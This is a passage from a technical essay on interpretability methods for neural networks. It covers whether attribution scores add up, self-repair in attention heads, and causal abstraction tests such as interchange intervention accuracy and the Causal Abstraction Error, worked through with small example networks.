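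The Owen value restores the sum by counting only orders in which the members of a group switch on one directly after another. This excludes the two orders in which $n_3$ comes between $n_1$ and $n_2$. Of the four that remain, $n_3$ is last in two, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are last in one each, so the scores are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. *Why Groups Matter* writes out the formulas for exactly this grouping:

$$\mathrm{OW}_1 = \tfrac14\big[v(1) - v(\varnothing) + v(12) - v(2) + v(13) - v(3) + v(123) - v(23)\big]$$

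$$\mathrm{OW}_2 = \tfrac14\big[v(2) - v(\varnothing) + v(12) - v(1) + v(23) - v(3) + v(123) - v(13)\big]$$

Adding the two lines cancels every term in which only one of the two neurons is on. This leaves $\tfrac12[v(12) - v(\varnothing)] + \tfrac12[v(123) - v(3)]$, the Shapley value of the pair. *What Moved the Alarm Score?* (2026) uses this cancellation for any number of groups of two. For groups of any size, *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) gives a more intuitive reason: a member's Owen value is its share of the group's Shapley value, so the shares must sum to that value.

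*Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) extends the method to several nested levels, so it could handle neurons inside clusters inside MLP blocks. However, a neuron's score depends on how the researcher grouped the others. Grouping $n_2$ with $n_3$ instead would raise the score of $n_1$ from 1/4 to 1/2 without any change to the network. And because the scores add up for any grouping of any network, the fact that they do isn't evidence that a particular grouping is right.

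Owen values also require each neuron to belong to exactly one group, but a neuron can contribute to many features. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, faced the same problem with genes that belong to several biological pathways. They added up the scores of the genes in each pathway, corrected for genes counted more than once, and put genes in no pathway into a residual. A similar method could work for neurons and features, but the correction is a convention for dividing credit, so an experiment would still have to show that the division matches what the network does.

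Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because scoring $M$ units requires the network's output for all $2^M$ combinations of them. For 18 neurons, that is 262,144 runs. Jullum and colleagues calculate that, for 50 inputs in five groups, scoring the groups instead of the inputs reduces the computation by a factor of more than $10^{13}$.

Importance scores can add up to the correct total without accurately predicting the effect of ablating each input. Sivill and Flach give the example $y = x_1 + 2x_2x_3$, with all inputs at 1 and a reference of 0. All three Shapley values are 1, so they sum to 3 as they should. But setting $x_2$ to zero lowers the output by 2, while setting $x_1$ to zero lowers it by 1.

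### Redundant units and self-repair

In the product network, ablation scores sum to too much. They can also sum to too little, as with the earlier network that outputs 1 when at least one of two neurons is active. One can write it as

$$y = \max(n_1, n_2)$$

With both neurons at 1, ablating either one alone scores 0 and ablating both scores 1, so the interaction is +1. The Shapley values are 1/2 each, because whichever neuron switches on first raises the output. Integrated gradients need a convention, because the two neurons are equal along the whole path and the maximum has no unique gradient there. Any convention that divides the gradient between them gives a total of 1.

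Language models often behave similarly. When an earlier component is removed, later ones partly compensate, which is called self-repair. The best-known case is in GPT-2 small, on the Mary and John task that Mahale also used. Attention heads called name movers copy "Mary" to the output. After researchers ablate them, backup heads start copying the name, and heads that normally make the name less likely have less effect.

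Ablating heads one at a time is a poor way to find the backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked 141 of the model's 144 heads, leaving out the three main name movers, and checked where eight known backup heads ranked. Ranking by single ablations in the intact model placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head about 60% of the time, barely better than chance. Ranking by how much each head's importance grew after the name movers were removed raised this to 94%. A low ablation score is therefore weak evidence that a head plays no part in a behaviour.

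Backup heads explain only part of self-repair. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. As more heads were removed, the backup heads responded more strongly and the heads that suppress copying had less effect, until their suppression had almost disappeared by the tenth removal. Earlier work by Rushing and Nanda attributes another part of self-repair to LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream and can enlarge the remaining contributions when one disappears.

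*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much apparent repair is opposition already present in the intact model. Suppose head A adds 4 to the right answer's logit, and a later head B subtracts half of whatever A adds, for a net contribution of 2. Ablating A removes both effects, so the logit falls by 2 rather than 4. Half of the damage seems to have been repaired, although no backup has become active. Ablating B raises the logit by 2. The scores for A and B are therefore 2 and −2, which sum to 0, but ablating both heads lowers the logit by 2.

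So idle backup heads and active opposing heads can both make the sum too small. Ablating the later head in the intact model can often tell them apart, since an idle backup should score about 0 and an opposing head should score below 0. On the task with names, all seven heads that followed the paper's proposed law for how responses grow with the size of an ablation were opposing heads. That doesn't rule out backups, because a head that is idle until the name movers are removed would be unlikely to follow such a law.

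### Conserving the total from layer to layer

Relevance patching, or RelP, is a gradient-based approximation to patching. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) bases the method on an older technique called layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share among the units of the next layer down, and so on. A unit's share, called its relevance, is its activation multiplied by a coefficient that the propagation rules determine. Relevance is conserved when the shares in every layer add up to the same total.

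Importance scores computed from ordinary gradients don't add up correctly in a transformer, so RelP changes how gradients pass through several operations. It treats attention weights, the denominator in LayerNorm and the nonlinear factor in an activation function as constants. This makes most of the model linear for a given input, so multiplying activations by gradients gives scores that add up correctly.

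The exception is the gated MLP block that most current language models use, which multiplies two functions of the same input. Arora and colleagues show that when the block's nonlinearity is frozen, activation times gradient sums to twice the block's output. This follows from Euler's theorem, which says that if multiplying all inputs by $\alpha$ multiplies the output by $\alpha^k$, then the inputs times their gradients sum to $k$ times the output. Here $k$ is 2, so RelP halves the gradient wherever two signals multiply.

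The product network has $k = 3$, and activation times gradient gives 1 for each neuron and 3 in total. If the network computes $(n_1 n_2)\,n_3$ in two steps, the half rule gives 1/2 to $n_3$ and 1/2 to the product $n_1 n_2$, which it then splits into 1/4 for each of $n_1$ and $n_2$. These are the Owen values for the same grouping. A network that computes $n_1(n_2 n_3)$ has the same output for every input, but the half rule gives $n_1$ a score of 1/2 instead of 1/4. RelP scores therefore depend on the order in which the network combines its units, which experiments on the three neurons alone could not reveal.

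Conservation also depends on measuring relevance from zero. In patching, RelP multiplies each unit's coefficient by the difference between the unit's values on two inputs, so the totals may no longer match. Suppose all three neurons are at 1/2 on the second input. The output falls from 1 to 1/8, a change of −7/8, but the neurons' scores are −1/8, −1/8 and −1/4, which total −1/2. The product $n_1 n_2$ falls from 1 to 1/4, so its score is −3/8, while the scores of its two neurons total −1/4. The totals differ because the coefficients come from the first input and don't update as the values change, though a researcher might mistake the gap for a sign of a missing neuron.

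Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with actual patching on 100 pairs of prompts. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with patching was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for the ordinary gradient method. This is strong evidence that RelP identifies the important units on this task, but it doesn't show whether the scores add up to the right total, because correlation ignores their scale. The effects of patching units separately don't generally sum to the effect of patching them together, so a method that always conserves the total can't reproduce the separate effects exactly.

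### Keeping the remainder

Another way to make scores add up is to include whatever the explanation leaves out. For a sparse autoencoder, that is the error term $\varepsilon$. If $\nabla$ is the gradient of the output measure with respect to the activation $x$, then

$$\nabla \cdot x = \sum_i f_i\,(\nabla \cdot v_i) + \nabla \cdot b + \nabla \cdot \varepsilon$$

The left side is the total gradient score of the activation, which equals the sum of its coordinates' scores. The scores of the features, the constant and the error term always add up to this total. If a researcher leaves out the error term, the two totals differ by exactly its score.

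Marks and colleagues treated the error term as a node that can enter a circuit like any feature, and Arora and colleagues did the same when comparing neurons with features. But the scores would add up just as exactly for a useless dictionary, because the error term would account for nearly all of the total. The size of the error term's score is therefore more informative than a correct total. For subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues confirmed that removing the error nodes from the residual stream does more damage than removing those from attention and MLP outputs.

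The parameter decomposition in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* also keeps a remainder, beside the simple pieces of each weight matrix $W$:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each piece reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes another, $u_c$. The remainder $\Delta$ makes the sum exact, and training keeps $\Delta$ small. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) explicitly links these directions to features by treating $v_c$ as the information a piece reads from the activations and $u_c$ as the information it writes for later layers.

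In a small language model with 67 million parameters, the method found about 10,000 pieces in use, of which 205 mattered for a typical token. The original model had a loss of 2.71 (lower is better). With all the pieces and no remainder, the loss was 2.72, so almost nothing was missing from the sum. With only the pieces the method marked as important for each token, the loss was 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training compute. The full sum was therefore much more accurate than the short explanations of individual predictions, which are what people would read.

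Even when the pieces' weights sum exactly to the network's weights, the effects of removing the pieces may not add up. Suppose one piece supplies all the weights into $n_1$ in the product network and another supplies all the weights into $n_2$. Removing either piece lowers the output by 1, but removing both also lowers it by only 1. The method also gives each piece an importance between 0 and 1 for each token, but these numbers only indicate whether the piece can be removed, and they need not sum to the output.

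The method requires that the unimportant pieces can be removed in any combination without changing the output. This catches a problem that additive scores miss. If one piece adds 1 to the output and another subtracts 1, their ablation scores sum to 0, and removing both changes nothing. A researcher who tested only the joint removal would discard both, even though removing either alone changes the output. The method's stricter rule counts both as important. The rule is less helpful with redundant units. For $\max(n_1, n_2)$, marking either neuron as important would be enough, so the explanation could leave out the other.

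The decomposition only partly passed the stricter test. The researchers used an optimiser to search for the most damaging combination of supposedly unimportant pieces, then measured how far the model's predictions moved using the KL divergence, which is 0 for identical predictions. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 25 after 160. The researchers argue that complete robustness to such a search would not be desirable, but the result means that some combinations of "unimportant" pieces strongly affect the model's predictions.

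### How well the effects of features add up in language models

These small networks show that scores can fail to add up, but not how badly they fail in practice. Ma, Mei and Sala measured this for features in language models in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026). For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer and token position, removed random subsets of them, and recorded the change in the model's behaviour. They left the rest of the activation unchanged, including the error term. They used 256 subsets to fit a model in which each feature has a fixed effect, and 128 others to test it.

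Their main measure is the share of variation that the best such additive model leaves unexplained. A share of 0 means the effects add up perfectly. We can calculate the same share for the small networks if each neuron is on or off with equal probability. For the product of three neurons, the best additive model predicts $-1/4$ plus $1/4$ for every neuron that is on, which leaves 4/7 of the variation unexplained. For the maximum of two neurons, the share is 1/3.

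The main experiments covered six behaviours in Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B, at one fairly late layer in each model. The median share was between 1.5% and 8% overall, and between 2% and 4% for subject-verb agreement. So the effects of features in these layers came much closer to adding up than those in the small networks.

Despite this result, single ablation scores may not sum to the joint effect, because the additive model's effects are fitted to many different subsets. In the product network, each neuron's effect is 1/4 in the additive model, or 3/4 in total, but 1 under ablation. Researchers who want scores that predict the effect of removing several features would do better to fit them to many combinations than to remove features one at a time.

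The effects added up less well in earlier layers. The share for simple copying in Mistral-7B was 18% at layer 8 and 2% at layer 24, and eight of nine comparisons between early and late layers showed the same trend. This is probably because an early change passes through more nonlinear computation before it reaches the output. Ma and colleagues also found the trend in eight of nine comparisons when they replaced the features with random rotations of the same directions, which supports this explanation.

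At the main layers, the learned features had a lower unexplained share than the random rotations in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. The difference was large for subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B (2.2% against 12%) but negligible for comparing numbers in the same model (6.5% against 6.6%).

Adding a term for every pair of features improved the predicted ranking of subsets in all 18 combinations. In most of them, the pairs accounted for more than 60% of what the additive model had missed. If they accounted for all of it, the Shapley values of the features in any group would sum to the group's own Shapley value, because the two can differ only when at least three units interact. Since the pairs left some variation unexplained, the two would be only approximately equal.

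A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the effects of features add up, so a small error term is not enough reason to sum their scores. Ma and colleagues compared six sparse autoencoders at the same place in Gemma-3 1B. They found that reconstruction quality on a prompt had almost no relation to how often the additive model got the direction of an effect wrong, while the unexplained share had a moderate relation to it.

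The worst results came from steering, where researchers add feature directions to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Ma and colleagues tested 1,024 combinations of 16 published steering features in Llama-3.1 8B on 1,400 difficult multiple-choice questions. The additive model left 64% of the variation in accuracy unexplained, slightly more than in the product network, and its correlation with the true ranking of the combinations was 0.59. Including pairs of features reduced the unexplained share to 39% and raised the correlation to 0.78.

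Each of these features was in a different layer, so an earlier one could change what a later one acted on, as the neurons before the agreement head in pythia-1b change the head's input. That may be why their effects combined so poorly, but the experiment also differed from the others in adding directions instead of removing them and measuring accuracy instead of logits.

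## Checking whether one level is a causal abstraction of another

An importance score reduces a unit's behavior to one number, so two explanations can give every unit the same score and still predict different results for the same experiment. Tests of causal consistency avoid this by treating the network and the explanation as causal models and comparing their results under matching interventions.

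### Causal models and abstraction maps

A structural causal model consists of variables, a set of possible values for each, and a mechanism that computes each variable from others. Many versions also include random noise, but *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) leaves it out because a network normally produces the same activations whenever it runs on the same input. An intervention such as $\mathrm{do}(n_1 = 0)$ replaces the mechanism of $n_1$ with the constant 0 and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. Ablation and patching are both interventions of this kind.

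A neural network is a causal model with one variable for every activation. An explanation is a second, coarser model with fewer variables. The abstraction map that connects them assigns each fine variable to a single coarse variable or to none, and gives each coarse variable a rule for computing its value from the fine variables assigned to it. In the network $y = n_1 n_2 n_3$, for example, we can assign $n_1$ and $n_2$ to a coarse variable $G$ with the rule $G = n_1 n_2$. The neuron values (1, 1) then become $G = 1$, while (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) all become $G = 0$. The third neuron and the output keep their own values.

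Let $L$ be the fine model, $H$ the coarse model and $\tau$ the map. If $\mu$ is an intervention on the fine model and $\omega(\mu)$ is its coarse counterpart, causal consistency requires that

$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(L_{\mu})\big) = \mathrm{Run}\big(H_{\omega(\mu)}\big)$$

On the left side of the equation, the experimenter intervenes on the neurons, runs the network and then summarises the result, while on the right they summarise the intervention first and then run the coarse model. Mathematicians call this a commuting condition, because summarising before or after the run gives the same result. If the groups don't overlap and the equation holds for every fine intervention that has a coarse counterpart, the coarse model is a constructive abstraction of the fine one.

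Some interventions on the fine model have no counterpart in the coarse one. Setting $n_1$ to 0 makes $G$ equal to 0 whatever $n_2$ is, so it corresponds to setting $G$ to 0. But setting $n_1$ to 1 leaves $G$ equal to $n_2$, so it doesn't correspond to setting $G$ to either value. The definition doesn't cover such interventions, so a perfect abstraction can leave many questions about single neurons unanswered.

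Geiger and colleagues show that every map of this kind combines three operations: dropping variables, merging variables into one, and merging several values into one. It is easy to go wrong when merging values. One of their examples is a network that computes the larger of two positive numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. It has three hidden units,

$$h_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2) \qquad h_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1) \qquad h_3 = x_1 + x_2$$

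and its output is half their sum. They drop $h_3$, merge $h_1$ and $h_2$, and reduce the merged variable to a yes-or-no value for whether $x_1$ is at least as large as $x_2$. The coarse model then outputs $x_1$ if the value is yes and $x_2$ if it is no.

The coarse model is right on every ordinary input and is presented as a constructive abstraction, but it fails when we intervene. If the input is (1, 5) and we overwrite $h_1$ and $h_2$ with their values from the input (5, 1), which are 4 and 0, the network outputs (4 + 0 + 6)/2 = 5. The coarse variable is now yes, so the coarse model outputs $x_1$, which is 1. The network's output depends on the size of the difference between the inputs as well as its direction. A coarse variable equal to $h_1 + h_2$ would pass, since the network uses only the sum of these two units.

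An explanation can leave out a variable because the explanation skips a step in the computation, or because the variable supposedly has no effect on the behaviour. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network that takes two pairs of inputs and outputs whether both pairs have the same relation, where the relation is either "same" or "different". The paper's coarse model has one variable for each pair, each matched to two units in the first hidden layer. It has no variable for the second hidden layer, although the whole computation passes through that layer. This omission is harmless because the coarse model only skips a step. But omitting a neuron because it supposedly has no effect on the behaviour relies on a claim about the network that an experiment could show to be false.

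### The test on three neurons

In practice, the test has four steps:

1. Choose values for one or more coarse variables, such as $G = 0$.
2. Choose neuron values that the map turns into that setting, such as $n_1 = 1$ and $n_2 = 0$.
3. Run both models on the same input with these interventions.
4. Translate the network's result into coarse variables and compare it with the coarse model's result.

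The experimenter then repeats this with other settings. Trying several sets of neuron values for the same coarse setting is important because the coarse model treats them as interchangeable.

The network with three neurons is small enough to test completely. The table compares it with three possible coarse models:

| $G$ | $n_3$ | Matching values of $n_1, n_2$ | Network's output | $Y = G\,n_3$ | $Y = \tfrac23 G + \tfrac13 n_3$ | $Y = G$ |
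| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The model $Y = G\,n_3$ is right in every row, so it is a constructive abstraction. But as we saw earlier, the network's ablation scores are not additive.

The second model uses the integrated-gradients scores of the pair and the third neuron as weights. The scores sum to 1, the full change in output, but the model's errors in the four rows are 0, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, a mean of 0.25. Any weights $a$ and $1 - a$, with $a$ between 0 and 1, give the same mean, because the errors are then 0, $a$, $1 - a$ and 0. The model makes these errors because it adds two effects that the network multiplies.

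The first model is causally consistent but lacks additive agreement, while the second has only additive agreement, so neither property implies the other. A network that simply added its three neurons could have both.

The third model, $Y = G$, leaves out $n_3$. If $n_3$ stays at 1, a researcher who intervenes only on $n_1$ and $n_2$ would find no errors. The model is wrong when $G$ is 1 and $n_3$ changes to 0. This is a realistic risk for circuits in language models, because researchers might test the parts inside a circuit thoroughly while everything outside it keeps its usual values.

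The test can also reject the map. Suppose we define $G$ as 1 when at least one of $n_1$ and $n_2$ is 1. The neuron values (1, 0) and (1, 1) then both map to $G = 1$, but when $n_3$ is 1, the network outputs 0 for the first pair and 1 for the second. A coarse mechanism can't give both outputs, whatever formula we use for $Y$.

More than one grouping can pass the test. We could instead group $n_1$ and $n_3$, define $K = n_1 n_3$, and use the model $Y = K\,n_2$, which also passes every intervention. So two teams could publish different coarse explanations of this network and both be right.

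### Interchange intervention accuracy

A language model has too many possible activations to test them all, and many combinations would never occur on real text. Researchers therefore usually rely on patching. They run one input, the "base", and replace some of the values it produces with those from another input, the "source". Making the same swap in the network and in the coarse model is called an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps for which the network's output matches the coarse model's.

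For example, if the base is (1, 1, 1) and the source is (0, 1, 1), swapping in the source's values for the pair $n_1, n_2$ gives the network the values (0, 1, 1), and it outputs 0. In the coarse model, $G$ is 0 on the source and $n_3$ is 1 on the base, so $Y = G\,n_3$ is also 0, and the swap counts as a success. For subject-verb agreement, the coarse variable could be the subject's number, and swapping it should change which verb form the network gives the higher probability.

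IIA is convenient because it doesn't require a complete value map. The experimenter only needs to know which units correspond to the coarse variable, since the source input supplies their values. But IIA checks only the output, so an explanation can describe an intermediate variable wrongly and still score 100%.

IIA can also miss errors in the output if it only counts whether the top answer is right. Suppose the coarse model is $Y = \tfrac12 G + \tfrac12 n_3$, and both it and the network answer "yes" only when their output is above 1/2. The coarse model gives 0, 1/2, 1/2 and 1 in the four rows of the table, so it answers "yes" only in the last row, as the network does. Its IIA is 100% even though its average error is 0.25. This matters to anyone using the explanation to predict how far a logit will move, not just which answer the network will give.

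### The Causal Abstraction Error

Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, propose a measure that avoids these problems, which they call the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE). For models without noise, it is

$$\mathrm{CAE} = \mathbb{E}_{\nu,\,\mu}\Big[D\big(H(\mathcal{Y} \mid \mathrm{do}(\nu)),\; \tau(L(\mathcal{Y} \mid \mathrm{do}(\mu)))\big)\Big]$$

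Here $\nu$ is a coarse intervention, $\mu$ is a matching fine one, and $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of coarse variables to compare, which can include intermediate variables as well as the output. $D$ measures the difference between two results, for example as squared error. A CAE of 0 means the two models agreed on all the interventions tried. Some earlier measures used the largest error over all interventions, but an average is easier to estimate from a sample.

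The experimenter can draw the sample in two ways. In the top-down version, the experimenter randomly chooses how many coarse variables to set, which ones, and their values, then finds neuron values to match. In the bottom-up version, the experimenter chooses neuron values first and translates them into coarse values. Both give an error of 0 for a perfect abstraction, but they can give different errors for an imperfect one. For $Y = \tfrac23 G + \tfrac13 n_3$, using the absolute difference, choosing $G$ and $n_3$ uniformly gives the 0.25 calculated above. If we choose the three neurons uniformly instead, $G$ is 1 only a quarter of the time, and the error falls to 5/24, or about 0.21. Reported errors are therefore comparable only if the researchers sampled interventions in the same way.

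The most important addition is a test of the variables that the explanation leaves out. In some runs, the experimenter overwrites them with random values. The coarse model has no such variables, so it doesn't change, and any resulting change in the network's output adds to the error. For $Y = G$, choosing $n_3$ at random gives an error of 1 whenever $G$ is 1 and $n_3$ is 0, which happens in a quarter of such runs.

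### How well the measures detect wrong explanations

Comparing measures of this kind requires explanations known to be right or wrong, which are rare for trained networks. Méloux and colleagues therefore built a benchmark of ten simulated systems with well-understood coarse descriptions. The systems include a gas of interacting particles that roughly follows the ideal gas law, populations of predators and prey, two models of heat flow, a gene network, and the MOS 6502 processor, described by its transistors at one level and by its logic gates or instructions at another. Another is a small transformer that a compiler produced from a program for ranking numbers. For each system, the researchers wrote the correct abstraction map by hand and created invalid versions by changing the model, the map or the conditions.

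They tried over thirty measures. Some compared only the two models' outputs, while others compared how sensitive the outputs were to each input, or what information the internal states contained. Only the causal measures reliably distinguished valid from invalid explanations, as one would expect, since very different mechanisms can produce the same outputs on ordinary inputs.

Six smaller experiments are more informative about why measures fail. Each has a wrong explanation that looks right until someone makes a particular intervention:

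| What is wrong with the explanation | IIA | CAE without disturbing omitted variables | CAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It omits a resource that affects the number of prey | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| It omits two variables that can switch the output on when they differ | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| It has $m = 3x$ instead of $m = 2x$, and a later step cancels the mistake | Missed | Caught | Caught |
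| It has $y$ depend on $m$, when $x$ causes each of them separately | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| It is wrong about a value of $m$ that no input produces | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| It has $x$ cause $m$ and $y$ separately, when $y$ depends on $m$ | Missed | Caught | Caught |

CAE detected all six and IIA detected two. The first two rows show the same problem as $Y = G$, in which the omitted variables have no effect until something disturbs them.

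The exact score for IIA is hard to interpret. IIA missed the mistake in the last row, although by the usual definition I would expect swapping $m$ between inputs to reveal it, because $y$ would change in the system but not in the explanation. It caught the mistake in the fifth row, which I would expect it to miss because no source input produces the value in question. The count of two may therefore partly reflect how the benchmark implements IIA. The miss in the third row is a clearer limitation, as IIA never checks $m$ itself.

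About 30 interventions were usually enough for the causal measures to detect an invalid explanation, although the simulated gas needed more. The number depends on how often the explanation is wrong. If it fails on one intervention in ten, the chance that 30 random interventions all miss the failure is about 4%. If it fails on one in a thousand, that chance is 97%, and a 95% chance of finding a failure requires about 3,000 interventions. Méloux and colleagues confirmed this relationship using compiled transformers that rank between 2 and 15 numbers. Their wrong explanation failed only when the first number was the smallest, and the number of interventions needed grew in proportion to the length of the list. The size of the network doesn't matter in itself, which is encouraging for large language models, but rare failures are often the ones people most want an explanation to predict.

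The benchmark is good evidence that researchers should disturb the parts they leave out, but weaker evidence about how well CAE would work on a trained language model. Only two of the ten main systems have any omitted variables to disturb, and the only transformer among them was compiled from a known program. The cut-offs for a good score (at most 0.10 for a valid explanation and at least 0.15 for an invalid one) also came from looking at the results on the same benchmark.

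Disturbing omitted variables can also push a system into abnormal states. The random disturbances sometimes did this in the experiment with the unreachable value, so the valid explanation scored worse and the gap between right and wrong explanations shrank. The same could happen in a language model if random noise in thousands of neurons produced activations unlike any that occur on real text.

### Maps that can match anything

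A constructive abstraction needs groups of neurons that don't overlap, but features share neurons. To handle this, researchers first rewrite a layer's activations in new coordinates and then group those coordinates. They call the function that does the rewriting an alignment map. It has to be invertible, so that an experimenter can change one new coordinate and convert the result back into neuron activations:

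$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h) \text{ with the chosen coordinates replaced}\big)$$

If $\phi$ is a rotation, each new coordinate is a direction in the activations. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that a rotation was enough to find the expected variables in a network trained to compare two pairs of objects, even though no groups of neurons matched them. Researchers usually find the rotation with distributed alignment search, which adjusts $\phi$ by gradient descent until swaps in the network produce the outputs that the coarse model predicts. The search therefore optimises roughly the same quantity that IIA measures, although researchers compute IIA on inputs held out of the search.

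Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires $\phi$ to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if $\phi$ can be any invertible function, then any algorithm for a task counts as an abstraction of any network that solves it, given some fairly weak assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
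- Every layer preserves all the information about the input, so that no two inputs give the same activations.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network gives the right answer on every input.

The proof constructs the map one layer at a time. Since a layer's activations identify the input exactly, $\phi$ can run the algorithm on that input and write a variable's value into one new coordinate. The other coordinates keep the information that later layers need. When an experimenter changes the new coordinate, $\phi^{-1}$ looks up activations from which the rest of the network will produce the output that the algorithm requires. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist.

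The theorem concerns interventions whose values come from other inputs, as in IIA, and it only shows that a map exists. Sutter and colleagues also tested whether gradient descent could find one. They first used a small network that had learned to compare two pairs of inputs. With flexible nonlinear maps, IIA was almost perfect in every layer. With rotations, it fell sharply in the third layer, which might suggest that the relevant variables were no longer there. Before the network was trained, the most complex map already reached over 80% IIA.

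They then used the task with Mary and John, and an algorithm with a single variable for the order of the names. Of the Pythia language models they tested, only those with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size, even though these models can't do the task and so don't meet the theorem's last assumption. Such an alignment can't be evidence that the model uses the algorithm, because a model with random weights has learned nothing.

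An algorithm that copied the first input into its intermediate variable was harder to match. Its IIA stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, which is no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question. Sutter and colleagues think their nonlinear maps were not powerful enough for it. In another experiment, which used names, the map failed when the test sentences contained names that hadn't appeared during the search.

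Rotations gave more sensible results. In the model with 410 million parameters, their IIA rose during training roughly as the model learned the task. But a researcher who allows only rotations or other linear maps will miss any variable that the network stores nonlinearly, as some small recurrent networks do. Allowing nonlinear maps, however, risks finding any algorithm the researcher looks for. Sutter and colleagues call this trade-off the non-linear representation dilemma, and they don't know of a principled way to choose how complex a map should be.

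### Implementation and explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but deny that it makes causal abstraction useless. They compare it to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, under a loose enough definition of implementation, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. They reply that whether a network implements an algorithm is a separate question from whether saying so explains the network's behaviour.

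Geiger, Harding and Icard are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm even if the map between them is very strange, because the map still gives an experimenter real control. For example, suppose a circuit for comparing two pairs has an intermediate variable $D_1$ that records whether the first pair matches, and a second, $D_2$, that already holds the final answer. We can recover whether the second pair matches by checking whether $D_1$ and $D_2$ are equal. Described with one variable for each pair, the circuit looks just like one that compares each pair separately and then compares the results. But to set the variable for the first pair to "different", an experimenter has to fix $D_1$ and also rewire $D_2$ so that it depends only on the second pair. Many people would deny that the circuit really works by comparing the pairs separately. Geiger, Harding and Icard attribute this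 intuition to our standards for good explanations.

They think a good explanation helps people predict what the network will do on untested inputs or after more training. For example, if a network really compares pairs in two steps and can tell up arrows from down arrows, it should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. They cite evidence that variables found with linear maps help predict how language models behave on variations of a task, such as giving a price in a different currency. A map that works only on the inputs used to find it can't be used to make such predictions.

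I find this reply mostly convincing, and the failure on new names supports it, but it concedes a lot. If every algorithm counts as implemented, passing the test shows little until someone also shows that the map generalises, and the theory doesn't specify how far it must. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe the maps as strikingly difficult to find. That fits the algorithm that copied its first input, but not the perfect scores on randomly initialised language models.

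Restricting the search to linear maps doesn't remove the problem completely. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even a rotation can find a feature that the model doesn't use. Its example is subject-verb agreement, where the subject's gender should not affect whether the verb is singular or plural. But a rotation can combine a neuron that has no effect with a direction that carries grammatical number.

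For example, suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is an inert neuron that equals −3 for "The girl" and 3 for "The boy". The second equals −1 for singular subjects and 1 for plural ones, and the model chooses a plural verb when it is above 0. The activations are then (−3, −1) for "The girl" and (3, −1) for "The boy". A researcher who thinks that gender lies along the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ runs the model on "The girl" and replaces the value along this direction with the value from "The boy". This adds 3 to both coordinates and gives (0, 2). The second coordinate is now positive, so the model switches to a plural verb, although both subjects are singular. The researcher could easily conclude, wrongly, that changing the subject's gender changes the verb.

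New sentences wouldn't necessarily expose this mistake, because the inert neuron would respond to gender in those too. Disturbing the direction that the explanation treats as irrelevant, $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, would expose it, because changing the activations along that direction also changes the second coordinate and can change the verb. The two tests catch different mistakes, so an alignment should pass both. The second test would also penalise explanations that are correct but incomplete. In pythia-1b, for example, a claim about the head in layer 13 would show some error because of the second head that carries number, so a researcher would have to find the source of the error before rejecting the claim.

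## Chaining the checks from neurons to features to circuits

Researchers usually describe a network's neurons with features and then draw a circuit over some of those features. A team might test how well its features match the neurons, and how well its circuit matches the features, without comparing the circuit with the neurons. Whether the team can safely skip that comparison depends on how the errors of the two steps combine.

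### When both steps are exact

If the features are an exact abstraction of the neurons and the circuit is an exact abstraction of the features, the circuit is also an exact abstraction of the neurons. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (Rischel and Weichwald, 2021) credits this result to Rubenstein and colleagues (2017), and a similar one for a stricter kind of abstraction to Beckers and Halpern (2019).

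The proof is short. Let $A$ be the network of neurons, $B$ the feature model and $C$ the circuit, with maps $\tau_{AB}$ and $\tau_{BC}$ between them. If $\mu$ is an intervention on the neurons, and $\nu_B$ and $\nu_C$ are its counterparts at the other two levels, then

$$\tau_{BC}\big(\tau_{AB}(\mathrm{Run}(A_\mu))\big) = \tau_{BC}\big(\mathrm{Run}(B_{\nu_B})\big) = \mathrm{Run}(C_{\nu_C})$$

The first equality holds because the features abstract the neurons, and the second because the circuit abstracts the features.

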